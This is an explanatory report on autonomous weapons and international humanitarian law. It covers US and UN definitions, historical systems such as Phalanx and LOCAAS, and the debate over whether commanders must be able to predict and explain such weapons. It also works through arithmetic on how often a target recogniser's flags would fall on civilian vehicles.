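# Understanding autonomous weapons before and after use: anticipating engagements, reconstructing them, and legal accountability

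## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does its operator leave to it?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. The operator has usually decided what kind of object it may attack and within what area, but may not know which object it will strike or when. People therefore need prospective understanding before activation, meaning good grounds for expecting the weapon to attack some things and leave others alone. Afterwards, they need retrospective understanding, meaning a way to establish what the weapon did, in response to what inputs, and why.

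The definition is American and appears almost word for word in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. The directive classifies weapons by what they can do after activation, regardless of what they look like. A weapon whose operator can stop an engagement still counts as autonomous if it can proceed without further human input; the Department calls it operator-supervised. Semi-autonomous weapons are a separate class, meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. In 2026 the White House told the Department to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t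 Need an Overhaul*.

States took longer to agree on wording. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, wrote that international forums still had no agreed definition. On 4 September the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted a working characterization. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and the technological components that work with it, which together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari objects in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this wording is very wide. It might cover sensors and analytical software that are not weapons, because they could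 contribute to an attack.

The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that whether a system fits the characterization depends only on its capability, not on its designer's purpose or its primary function. He also drew much the same distinction as the Pentagon between a group of targets that the attacking side's personnel have selected and a class of targets within which the system selects what to hit. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, included the related point that a system is not excluded from the characterization because a human set the parameters of its targets.

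The stress on capability matters when people choose not to use all of a weapon's autonomy. The American company Anduril makes the Altius series of drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each strike. Just Security describes the Altius as a weapon that could be autonomous but that its users operate semi-autonomously. On the Chair's reading, its classification would depend only on whether it can strike without the operator's approval.

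None of these definitions requires machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. One of the clearest cases is CAPTOR, which the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the ocean floor, with a sonar that filtered out surface ships and triggered the torpedo's release when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, classes CAPTOR as autonomous, although the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. CAPTOR worked from a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that leads a weapon to treat an object as a target. Machine learning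 allows far more detailed profiles, drawn from camera images for instance, and so a wider range of targets in more cluttered places. Ukrainian intelligence has described a munition of this kind, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly use AI to find, select and strike targets without a radio link.

### One attack with three weapons

How much an operator leaves to the machine is easiest to see by following an attack from the planning table to the impact.

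Suppose a commander wants to sink a particular frigate with a homing missile. Staff identify the ship, judge it to be a lawful target and estimate where it will be when the missile arrives. The operator enters that position and fires. People have now chosen the individual target and the approximate place and time of the strike. When the missile reaches the area, its seeker switches on and its software steers it towards an object in view. If the frigate is alone there, the software determines only the final course and the point of impact. If a tanker has sailed into view, the software may determine which ship is hit. The U.S. Department of Defense still classes such munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker activates. The classification therefore depends on how well people aim and time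 the shot, as well as on the hardware. Homing weapons have been used in combat since at least May 1943, when the American "Fido" torpedo, which used underwater microphones to home in on German submarines, was introduced.

Some munitions are hard to classify. The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, is a guided dispenser that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles spread across as much as 15 acres. An operator chooses the group, and each submunition selects its own armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones now search the area for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that any person has "selected" those tanks.

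A ship's missile defence leaves more to the machine. The best-known example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980. Before any attack, the crew decide when conditions call for automatic operation, and the weapon's settings determine which kinds of approaching object count as threats. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how, once switched on, Phalanx runs the whole cycle without operator input, from searching the sky to checking whether it has destroyed the incoming missile. It selects the individual missile and when to fire, within limits the crew have already set on the type of target, the period of operation and the place, which is the air around their own ship.

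Larger American air defences, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, have automatic modes for raids too big for human operators to handle. Crews can quickly take back control, an ability CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. In a mass raid, however, crews may have only seconds to intervene. The Pentagon exempts such systems from the senior review that most new autonomous weapons must pass, as long as an operator supervises them and they defend crewed platforms or occupied bases against objects rather than people.

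The operator knows least when using a loitering munition, which searches an area for something to attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed one called the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt ballistic missile launchers that hid, fired and moved off. Planners would approve a library of target signatures and set a search area, and an operator would launch the weapon from up to 70 miles away. LOCAAS would then search as much as 62 square miles and attack an object that matched a signature in the library. People would set the target description, the area and the duration, while the weapon would determine which launcher to strike, where and when, and therefore which bystanders were at risk. Tests succeeded, but the Department of Defense never fielded the weapon because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search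 area or duration grew. A data link back to the operator would have reduced that risk but added expense and a new vulnerability.

Area and time are a concern because the area in which a moving target could be grows quickly. If the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched the whole area that the enemy ship could have reached at full speed since launch. After half an hour, a ship making 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle's area is four times as large. As the circle grows, it may take in vessels that nobody considered when planning the attack.

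In all three cases humans do part of the selecting, and Sari's analysis centres on this. He describes choosing a target as a process of narrowing, in which people set the category and the machine finds an instance of it, so he thinks the useful question about any weapon is how the operator and the system divide the work.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. It places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Three of its rules matter most for attacks.

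- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians, unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify that the target is a military one and to spare civilians.

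A commander who launches a loitering munition has to apply all three rules to a target description and an area, rather than to a known ship in a known place, as in the attack on the frigate. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites a report on munitions that home in on radars but cannot recognise civilians close to the radar. A radar beside an apartment block and one alone in the desert fit the target profile equally well. Both may be military objectives, so attacking either could satisfy distinction, but attacking the one beside the apartment block might kill dozens of residents whom no human weighed against the advantage of destroying it. Phalanx has raised fewer such difficulties because its targets are missiles and military aircraft, mostly far from civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can finish verifying targets before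 activating a weapon that has yet to find them.

An engagement is one application of force against one selected target. It is unlawful if it breaks IHL, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. The Pentagon uses the term "unintended engagement" for the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. If a missile battery shoots down a fighter from its own side, the engagement is unintended but not necessarily unlawful. A commander who deliberately sends a munition against a village has carried out an unlawful engagement, even though it was intended.

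### Four words for understanding

Much of the vocabulary for discussing what people can know about these weapons goes back to *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It pairs two demands, that an intelligent system do what people expect of it and that it do so for reasons they can understand. The words "predictable" and "understandable" had no settled meaning at the time, according to UNIDIR's press release for the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020). Later debate has used four terms, but states dropped all four from the GGE's final text in September 2026 (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

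Predictability is how well people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently the system performs as intended in stated conditions. A simple heat-seeking missile that steers towards the hottest source in view will follow a decoy flare nearly every time, so around flares it is predictable but unreliable. A munition that hit the right vehicle in 98 of 100 trials on a desert range would be reliable in those conditions, but a commander would learn little from that result about what it would do in a town full of delivery vans.

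Explainability is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms that the relevant people can use. A system can be predictable even when nobody can explain its output. For example, a neural network, the kind of trained software behind most modern image recognition, might identify one model of tank so reliably that its users can predict the result, without anyone being able to say which features of the image produce the match.

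Traceability is the ability to track and reconstruct a system's data, versions, settings and decisions from records. A traceable system can still be unpredictable. For example, a munition could store every camera frame and internal score and still strike a vehicle that no one expected it to hit. Understanding how a system works also doesn't make it traceable. Engineers may be able to explain exactly how an old rule-based air defence system chooses its targets, but if nobody kept the radar data, an investigator cannot show why it fired on a given night.

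Sources define these terms differently. The U.S. Department of Defense calls AI "traceable" when the relevant personnel appropriately understand its technology, development and operation, and its methods, data sources and documentation can be audited. This is closer to explainability plus development records than to a record of what the system did in use. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) treats explainability, predictability and reliability as aspects of transparency. It distinguishes explainability, a workable technical account of how a system reaches its outputs, from interpretability, which is whether the system's operators can follow its reasoning.

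Predictability and reliability mainly help a commander decide whether to launch. The commander needs to know what will probably happen, but can manage without knowing why if the forecast is good enough. Explainability and traceability are mostly useful after the weapon has been used, when people know the outcome and need to work out how it came about and whether it will happen again.

The division between before and after use is not strict. Salmanowitz points out that explanations would help during simulated trials, because testers could see which cues a system relied on and better judge how it would handle new ones. If a system scored well only because every tank in the trials stood on sand, an explanation might expose the fault before the weapon was fielded. Version records also matter before a launch, since test results are evidence about a weapon only if it runs the software that the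 testers used. Logs from one engagement improve the forecast for the next, and the Pentagon's directive provides for collecting data after fielding for this sort of reason. Predictability also matters after an engagement, when a court wants to know what the commander could have foreseen.

### Who has to understand

The directive calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", whose needs differ considerably. A developer needs to understand the system's internal workings well enough to find and correct faults. A tester needs to know how the system behaves across a range of realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and in which conditions it begins to fail.

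The commander, who decides on the attack, needs the tester's results in a form that shows what the weapon is likely to hit in this area over this period, and what could go wrong. Marijan asks whether a commander must also understand how each node of an AI system connects to the others, but does not settle how much understanding is required. The operator, who activates or supervises the weapon, needs less theory and more current information. Under the directive, an operator's display must indicate clearly which actions the person performs and which the system performs, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

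An investigator arrives after all of them, often having had no part in building or using the weapon, and depends on what others chose to record. A court comes later still and may need an engineer to explain why the software matched a bus to the profile of a missile launcher. To judge the commander, it must also establish what the commander knew at launch, which the weapon's sensor log does not contain.

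## What does the law require people to understand before an attack?

No treaty explicitly requires commanders to understand an autonomous weapon before they use it. Lawyers who think commanders have this duty derive it mainly from Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 protects civilians and bans indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions that attackers must take. Some states, including the United States and Turkey, have not joined the Protocol, but its main rules on attacks also bind them as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states.

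Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must verify targets, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that helped to originate the Geneva Conventions, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a human always decides to launch. It rejects the idea, held by some proponents, that the weapon itself makes decisions.

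Each duty requires a forecast. To verify a target, a commander has to know what the target will be. To choose the weapon that endangers civilians least, someone has to estimate what each available weapon would do. Proportionality compares future harm with future advantage, and *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal study of opaque AI in weapons, treats the Protocol's words "expected" and "anticipated" as signs that the rule depends on foreseeability. Article 51 similarly makes an attack indiscriminate if the attackers use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

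With most weapons, a commander can predict the effects of an attack starting from a particular target. A crew that drops a guided bomb on a bridge has chosen the bridge and the minute, and can check who is crossing. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific object, the moment or the exact place, because these depend on what comes into the sensor's view. The commander therefore has to reason from what the weapon responds to and what it is likely to encounter while it is active. To predict which trucks on a road it will hit, for example, the commander needs to know both which trucks it would treat as missile launchers and what traffic uses the road.

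When people must have this knowledge depends on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. Some might say it begins at activation, others when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, because no human needs to do anything after that point. It finds support in a 1996 protocol on mines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply when soldiers lay the mine. If the ICRC is right, commanders must complete their legal assessment before they switch the weapon on. A later starting point would allow checks after activation, but nobody could make them with a munition that has no data link.

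Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They cannot do this with a weapon that they cannot recall or that acts too fast for a person to intervene. The ICRC does not accept the choice of such a weapon as an excuse. The rules on precautions may require attackers to use a weapon that lets a person intervene if this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

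The law does not require attackers to be certain. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that attackers who act reasonably and in good faith do not break IHL through accidents, bad luck or reasonable mistakes. They need only take precautions that are practically possible at the time, but they may not ignore relevant information they could have obtained, including information about how the weapon behaves.

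### The dispute over a duty to understand

The United States challenged the idea of a duty to understand autonomous weapons at the UN Group of Governmental Experts in September 2026. One draft paragraph called on states to ensure that people could understand these weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The US delegate replied that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and that no such norm exists in international humanitarian law, according to an automatic transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

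The objection was narrow, and the delegate proposed other wording, under which states should, as appropriate, use testing and evaluation to ensure that people can understand these weapons and use them in compliance with the rules on attacks. The United States was also willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, but it opposed a new prohibition that it thought existing ones already covered. Its main demand was that the text tie any reference to understanding to distinction, proportionality and precautions.

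Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security answered in a joint statement later that day. They conceded that IHL treaties do not list predictability as a separate requirement, but called it "an implicit operational necessity" because the duties to take precautions and assess proportionality depend on people being able to foresee the effects of an attack. Pakistan had made much the same argument that morning. Its delegate said that people cannot decide whether a use is lawful on the basis of its anticipated effects unless they can anticipate the system's behaviour.

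Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not require anyone to understand a weapon for its own sake, and an army does not breach it merely by storing a munition it doesn't understand. But a commander who attacks with that munition must verify the target and weigh the expected harm, and nobody can do either without some idea of what the munition will do.

Whether the duty to understand a weapon stands alone or follows from the rules on attacks still matters, because a duty that follows from those rules varies with the attack. Suppose a navy activates a homing torpedo in a stretch of sea that, on good evidence, contains only enemy warships. The crew need to know that the torpedo will stay in that stretch and stop running after a set time. They need to know little about how it distinguishes between ships, since every ship there is a lawful target. Near a shipping lane, the same crew would need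 to know a good deal about which sounds the torpedo identifies as a warship. A stand-alone duty could require the same amount of knowledge in both places.

The reply from Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute puts more weight on prediction than on explanation. People can sometimes foresee what a system will do without being able to explain why. India's delegate was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", saying they were not IHL terms and lacked a common interpretation. France supported explainability but warned that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary. Turkey's delegate argued that the text should ask only for adequate predictability, because nobody can guarantee how a complex system will behave. Australia suggested judging adequacy by whether the system is predictable and explainable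 enough to inform the human judgement that the law requires.

### How detailed the forecast must be

The ICRC, which reads the rules strictly, holds that commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. This includes allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Commanders do not have to predict the exact target and time of each engagement. Such a requirement would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, because its user by definition does not know these things. For example, a commander need not know which radar a weapon will hit, as long as it would be lawful to hit any radar that it might find.

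This test is stricter than one based on average expected harm. Suppose a munition might find a missile launcher at any one of ten sites. Nine are in open desert and the tenth is beside a building where 30 people live. If the sites are equally likely and a strike at the tenth would kill all 30 people, the expected number of deaths is three. A commander who weighed three deaths against the value of a launcher might approve the attack. On the ICRC's reading, the commander has to judge the tenth site separately. If 30 deaths would be excessive, the commander must exclude that site from the search area or call off the attack.

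The Protocol does not clearly settle whether attackers should measure military advantage for each strike or across an attack as a whole. Several states hold that they should measure it across the whole attack. The ICRC accepts this where the strikes serve a single objective, for example when loitering munitions attack the radars of one air defence system. Otherwise, it wants commanders to assess the advantage of each strike separately.

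How well people can make such a forecast depends on the weapon. A landmine has one of the simplest triggers, and the ICRC regards mines that detonate on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Soldiers who lay a pressure mine know exactly what sets it off, but they cannot know whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it, or whether that will happen tomorrow or in ten years. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes narrow predictability, knowing the process by which a system works, from broad predictability, knowing the outcome. A mine is highly predictable in the narrow sense but very unpredictable in the broad sense.

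States first tried to limit where and for how long mines could cause harm. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 1996 protocol on landmines added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that these limits did not go far enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them. Knowing exactly what triggers a weapon is therefore not enough if its user cannot say who or what will encounter it.

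An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, allows a better forecast. It responds to a radio signal that matches a stored signature, and staff can compare that signature with those of other transmitters in the area. A military radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that it contributes to military action because of what it is, so its legal status is unlikely to change between launch and impact. A commander can therefore often be confident about distinction without knowing which radar the missile will find. Proportionality is harder to judge because the commander also has to know where the radars might be and what surrounds them, as with the radar beside the apartment block.

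Some objects are military targets only because of how the enemy is using them at the time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. By then, a forecast that was correct when the weapon was activated would be wrong. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. It also wants them to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight.

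A commander using a loitering munition that recognises tanks with a trained model may not know what kinds of objects it could attack. It can attack anything the model scores highly enough, which might include some farm machinery, and nobody has a complete list of these objects. The commander can still limit the area, the hours and the number of strikes. Those limits may be enough where there are no civilians or civilian vehicles. In a town, they would cap the number of mistaken strikes, but the commander would still not know what might be hit by mistake.

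The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the person activating the weapon does not know what, if anything, other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. This goes beyond the wording of Article 51, under which an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective. An attacker could argue that they can direct a weapon at such an objective without knowing every error it might make, as long as they have good evidence that its error rate is low in conditions like those of the attack. An attacker without such evidence would find it hard to dispute the ICRC's conclusion.

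### Knowing what triggers a weapon and knowing how it works

Commanders can make these forecasts without being programmers. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 5*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) set out a more practical standard. All three speak for Article 36, an advocacy organisation named after the Protocol's article on weapons reviews. Moyes thinks that users of a weapon need a functional understanding of it, like the one the speakers have of the online platform they are talking on, whose inner workings none of them fully understands. Before using the weapon, users should be able to give a meaningful explanation of the external conditions that will trigger it to apply force. He compares this with European data protection law, which he says gives people subject to automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. Minor adds that a commander also needs to know which unintended objects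 would fit the target profile.

The ICRC goes somewhat further, saying that users should understand what the sensors are and how they work, the target profile, and the likely effects in the circumstances of the attack, including the risk of malfunction and how the system responds to enemy deception. It compares this with what crews need to know about precision-guided bombs. A crew needs to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can disrupt satellite guidance with false signals and laser guidance with smoke. The crew can plan around either problem without knowing how to build the guidance unit. Functional understanding in this fuller sense covers what triggers the weapon, what limits it and what can defeat it.

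Deeper technical knowledge is more useful earlier, when engineers can still change the design. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that few commanders could trace an algorithm's workings in the field, and that they could not meaningfully alter it there. Commanders need a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. Its developers should make the system interpretable from the outset, look for weaknesses during testing, and pass what they find to users as instructions and restrictions. As a warning, the study cites a Patriot air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. Designers had paid too little attention to the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them.

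This arrangement works if someone can write the functional description. For a weapon that follows explicit rules, engineers can list the speeds, shapes or frequencies that it accepts. They may not be able to derive such a list from a learned target profile. Moyes gives the example of a model that has learned to recognise tanks. If nobody knows which features it relies on, its user can say only that it will attack things that resemble tanks in some unexplained way, which Moyes does not consider a meaningful explanation. He suggests that such learning might be an unacceptable basis for a target profile. He considers a system that changes its profile after activation straightforwardly unacceptable, because the user could not have described the new profile beforehand.

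For learned systems, functional understanding is hard to separate from knowledge of internal workings. To find out what triggers the weapon, someone has to examine the model or test it on a great many objects.

### The case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants states to limit the unpredictability of autonomous weapons by treaty. In May 2021, the ICRC (2021) called for internationally agreed limits on these weapons, which it said could include common policy standards and good practice guidance as well as new law. In its December 2025 position paper, it asks for a binding prohibition on weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would cover weapons that are unpredictable by design, and the use of other weapons in circumstances that make their effects unpredictable.

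Customary law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as IHL requires. From this rule, the ICRC reasons that people who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot direct it either, and it calls using a weapon this way "blind firing". It is most concerned about systems that go on learning after activation, because these may apply force in circumstances that the user did not foresee. It also singles out complex swarms, in which interactions between the members can produce unexpected behaviour.

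The GGE's draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires. The United States objected in September that a ban of this kind would duplicate existing prohibitions. The ICRC agrees that the draft ban reflects the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, but it wants explicit wording because states disagree about what those rules imply for autonomous weapons. It also argues that bans work best when states adopt them before armies field the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. In August 2026 the United Nations and the ICRC again called for a treaty prohibiting unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026).

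The ICRC acknowledged in 2019 that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree because its environment triggers it, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would need a threshold. Under the 2025 position paper, users should be able to predict the effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", but the paper gives no figure.

A case about an older weapon gives some idea of how a court might apply such a standard. *Algorithmic fog of war* recounts that in 2007 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The rocket was too imprecise for use in a city, though it did not rely on opaque AI. This suggests that courts may care more about how large the uncertainty is, and what surrounds the target, than about what causes the uncertainty.

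The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a swarm whose performance engineers can describe only as a set of probabilities. Gunners also work with probabilities, but they usually know how widely their shells scatter around the aim point. A commander may have no comparable knowledge of how a swarm will behave in a new place. This difference supports the ICRC's concern about swarms and about systems that keep learning. It lends less support to the ICRC's broader suggestion that weapons incorporating machine learning are likely to have unpredictable effects, because developers can stop a trained model from changing before they field it and then measure how it behaves.

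### Weapons reviews and selection that nobody can explain

Commanders cannot run their own trials at the front, so most of what they know about a weapon has to come from the state that issued it. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This is called a weapons review. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and can attach conditions, such as allowing its use at sea but not in towns. Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

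William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders are entitled to assume a weapon issued to them is lawful, within the limits stated in its legal review and accompanying instructions. Commanders therefore also lack any information that the state lacks. If no one checked how a munition responds to buses, for example, the instructions cannot include a warning about them.

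Software makes it harder to decide when a state has to repeat the review. The ICRC requires a new one whenever a change, including one that comes from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. The GGE's draft asked for a further review when a modification had a "substantial" impact, and the United Kingdom preferred "material", a standard more familiar to weapons lawyers. New Zealand's delegate noted that a state might need a review just to find out whether the impact was substantial. For example, engineers might retrain a model on a few thousand new images and find its average score unchanged, even though it now mistakes different vans for launchers. A munition that kept learning in the field could need repeated reviews, which is a strong practical reason to freeze its software before issuing it.

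Reviewers also have to decide whether a selection process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain it. The ICRC thinks a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon in order to assess it. *Algorithmic fog of war* finds no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL and accepts that no weapon is perfectly accurate. But it concludes that fully opaque systems, which offer no interpretability, are inconsistent with states' obligations.

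Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and might later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests they may need to set thresholds for different uses, which testers could apply. Any use of force would probably require a high or very high level of trustworthiness. He also considers the objection that people make mistakes too. People can identify a human error and learn from it, he says, but they may be unable to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI process.

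The wording of Article 51 favours a test of behaviour. The test is whether attackers can direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and the article does not mention the reasons for the weapon's response. A process that reliably picks out enemy tanks and leaves other vehicles alone is discriminating in the ordinary sense, even if no engineer can explain it. Boothby's worry about wrong reasons matters for how anyone could know that the process is reliable. Trials provide evidence about the objects and conditions that the testers chose. A reviewer who knows that a munition responds to engine heat and the outline of a turret can reason about an untested case, such as a mobile crane in winter. Without that knowledge, the reviewer can only assume that the crane will produce the same result as the vehicles in the trials. The conditions of use therefore need to match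 those of the tests more closely when a weapon's responses are harder to explain.

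## How far can a system's engagements be predicted?

A weapon can behave completely consistently and still strike things nobody expected. Its recogniser, the software that compares sensor data with the target profile, is usually a fixed calculation once training ends, so the same image produces the same score each time. This consistency is technical predictability. Operational predictability is how well people can forecast what the weapon will do in a particular place against a particular enemy, including how many civilian objects it will strike. The distinction is close to the ICRC's between narrow and broad predictability. A commander who has to judge an attack in advance needs operational predictability.

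Technical predictability is less useful in the field than in the laboratory because a camera on a moving drone never records quite the same image twice. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in a neural network's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that nobody can test all conditions. Older weapons have less of this problem. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radars. They consider it predictable because its tracking functions are simple, although this is only technical predictability.

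### One recogniser in two places

Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions against military trucks in an area that holds 20 of them and 980 civilian vehicles. In trials, the recogniser flagged 95% of military trucks and 1% of civilian vehicles as targets. If those rates hold, it will flag an average of 19 military trucks and 9.8 civilian vehicles. If the munitions attack every flagged vehicle, about 34% of the strikes will hit civilian vehicles, even though the recogniser correctly ignores 99% of the civilian vehicles it scans.

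In an area with 20 vehicles of each kind, the same recogniser would flag 19 military trucks and 0.2 civilian vehicles on average, so only about 1% of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian. The table compares this change in location with two improvements to the software.

| Vehicles in the area | Recogniser | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 980 civilian | Flags 95% of military and 1% of civilian vehicles | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
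| 20 military, 980 civilian | Flags every military truck | 20 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | Makes half as many false flags | 19 | 4.9 | 21% |
| 20 military, 20 civilian | Flags 95% of military and 1% of civilian vehicles | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |

In any area with *m* military and *c* civilian vehicles, if the recogniser flags a fraction *d* of the military vehicles and *f* of the civilian ones, the civilian share of flags is *cf* / (*cf* + *md*). The formula uses the number of civilian vehicles and the false-flag rate only as a product, so halving either one has the same effect. To reduce the civilian share to 1% in the first area through software alone, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate to about one in 4,900, a 49-fold improvement. Planners might achieve the same reduction by choosing a stretch of road behind the front that civilians have left, without needing to know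 how the recogniser works.

A smaller area lowers the civilian share of flagged vehicles only if it changes the mix of vehicles. Half of the first area, with the same mix, would produce 9.5 correct flags and 4.9 wrong ones, so 34% of flags would still be wrong. The system would hit half as many civilian vehicles, but each strike would be just as likely to be a mistake.

Time limits help when civilians are moving past stationary targets. Suppose the 20 trucks are parked beside a road that carries 200 civilian vehicles an hour. In one hour, the recogniser would wrongly flag about two passing vehicles, or roughly 10% of its flags. After five hours, it would have wrongly flagged about ten, and civilian vehicles would again make up about a third of its flags.

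Capping the number of engagements doesn't change the share that involve civilians, but it limits the total harm. With three munitions in the first area, the commander should expect to hit about one civilian vehicle and can be sure of engaging no more than three. That maximum holds even if the trial results don't predict how the system behaves in use.

### When the error rates themselves change

The example assumes that the recogniser makes the same errors in the field as in the trials. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets out several ways that data in use can differ from training data. In a label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same, as when the share of civilian vehicles rises. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example when snow covers the trucks. In a concept shift, the inputs look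 the same but the correct answer changes. The ICRC's example of the bus that stops carrying soldiers is a concept shift, so recognising buses more accurately would not solve the problem.

Covariate shifts are a particular problem for armies because armies have little training data. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, notes that large, representative sets of military images are often too expensive or impossible to collect. The less varied the training images are, the more likely the weapon is to meet something unlike them. Repeated tuning can also make a weapon handle such shifts less well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. As they adjust it to do well there,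 it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody would notice before using it there.

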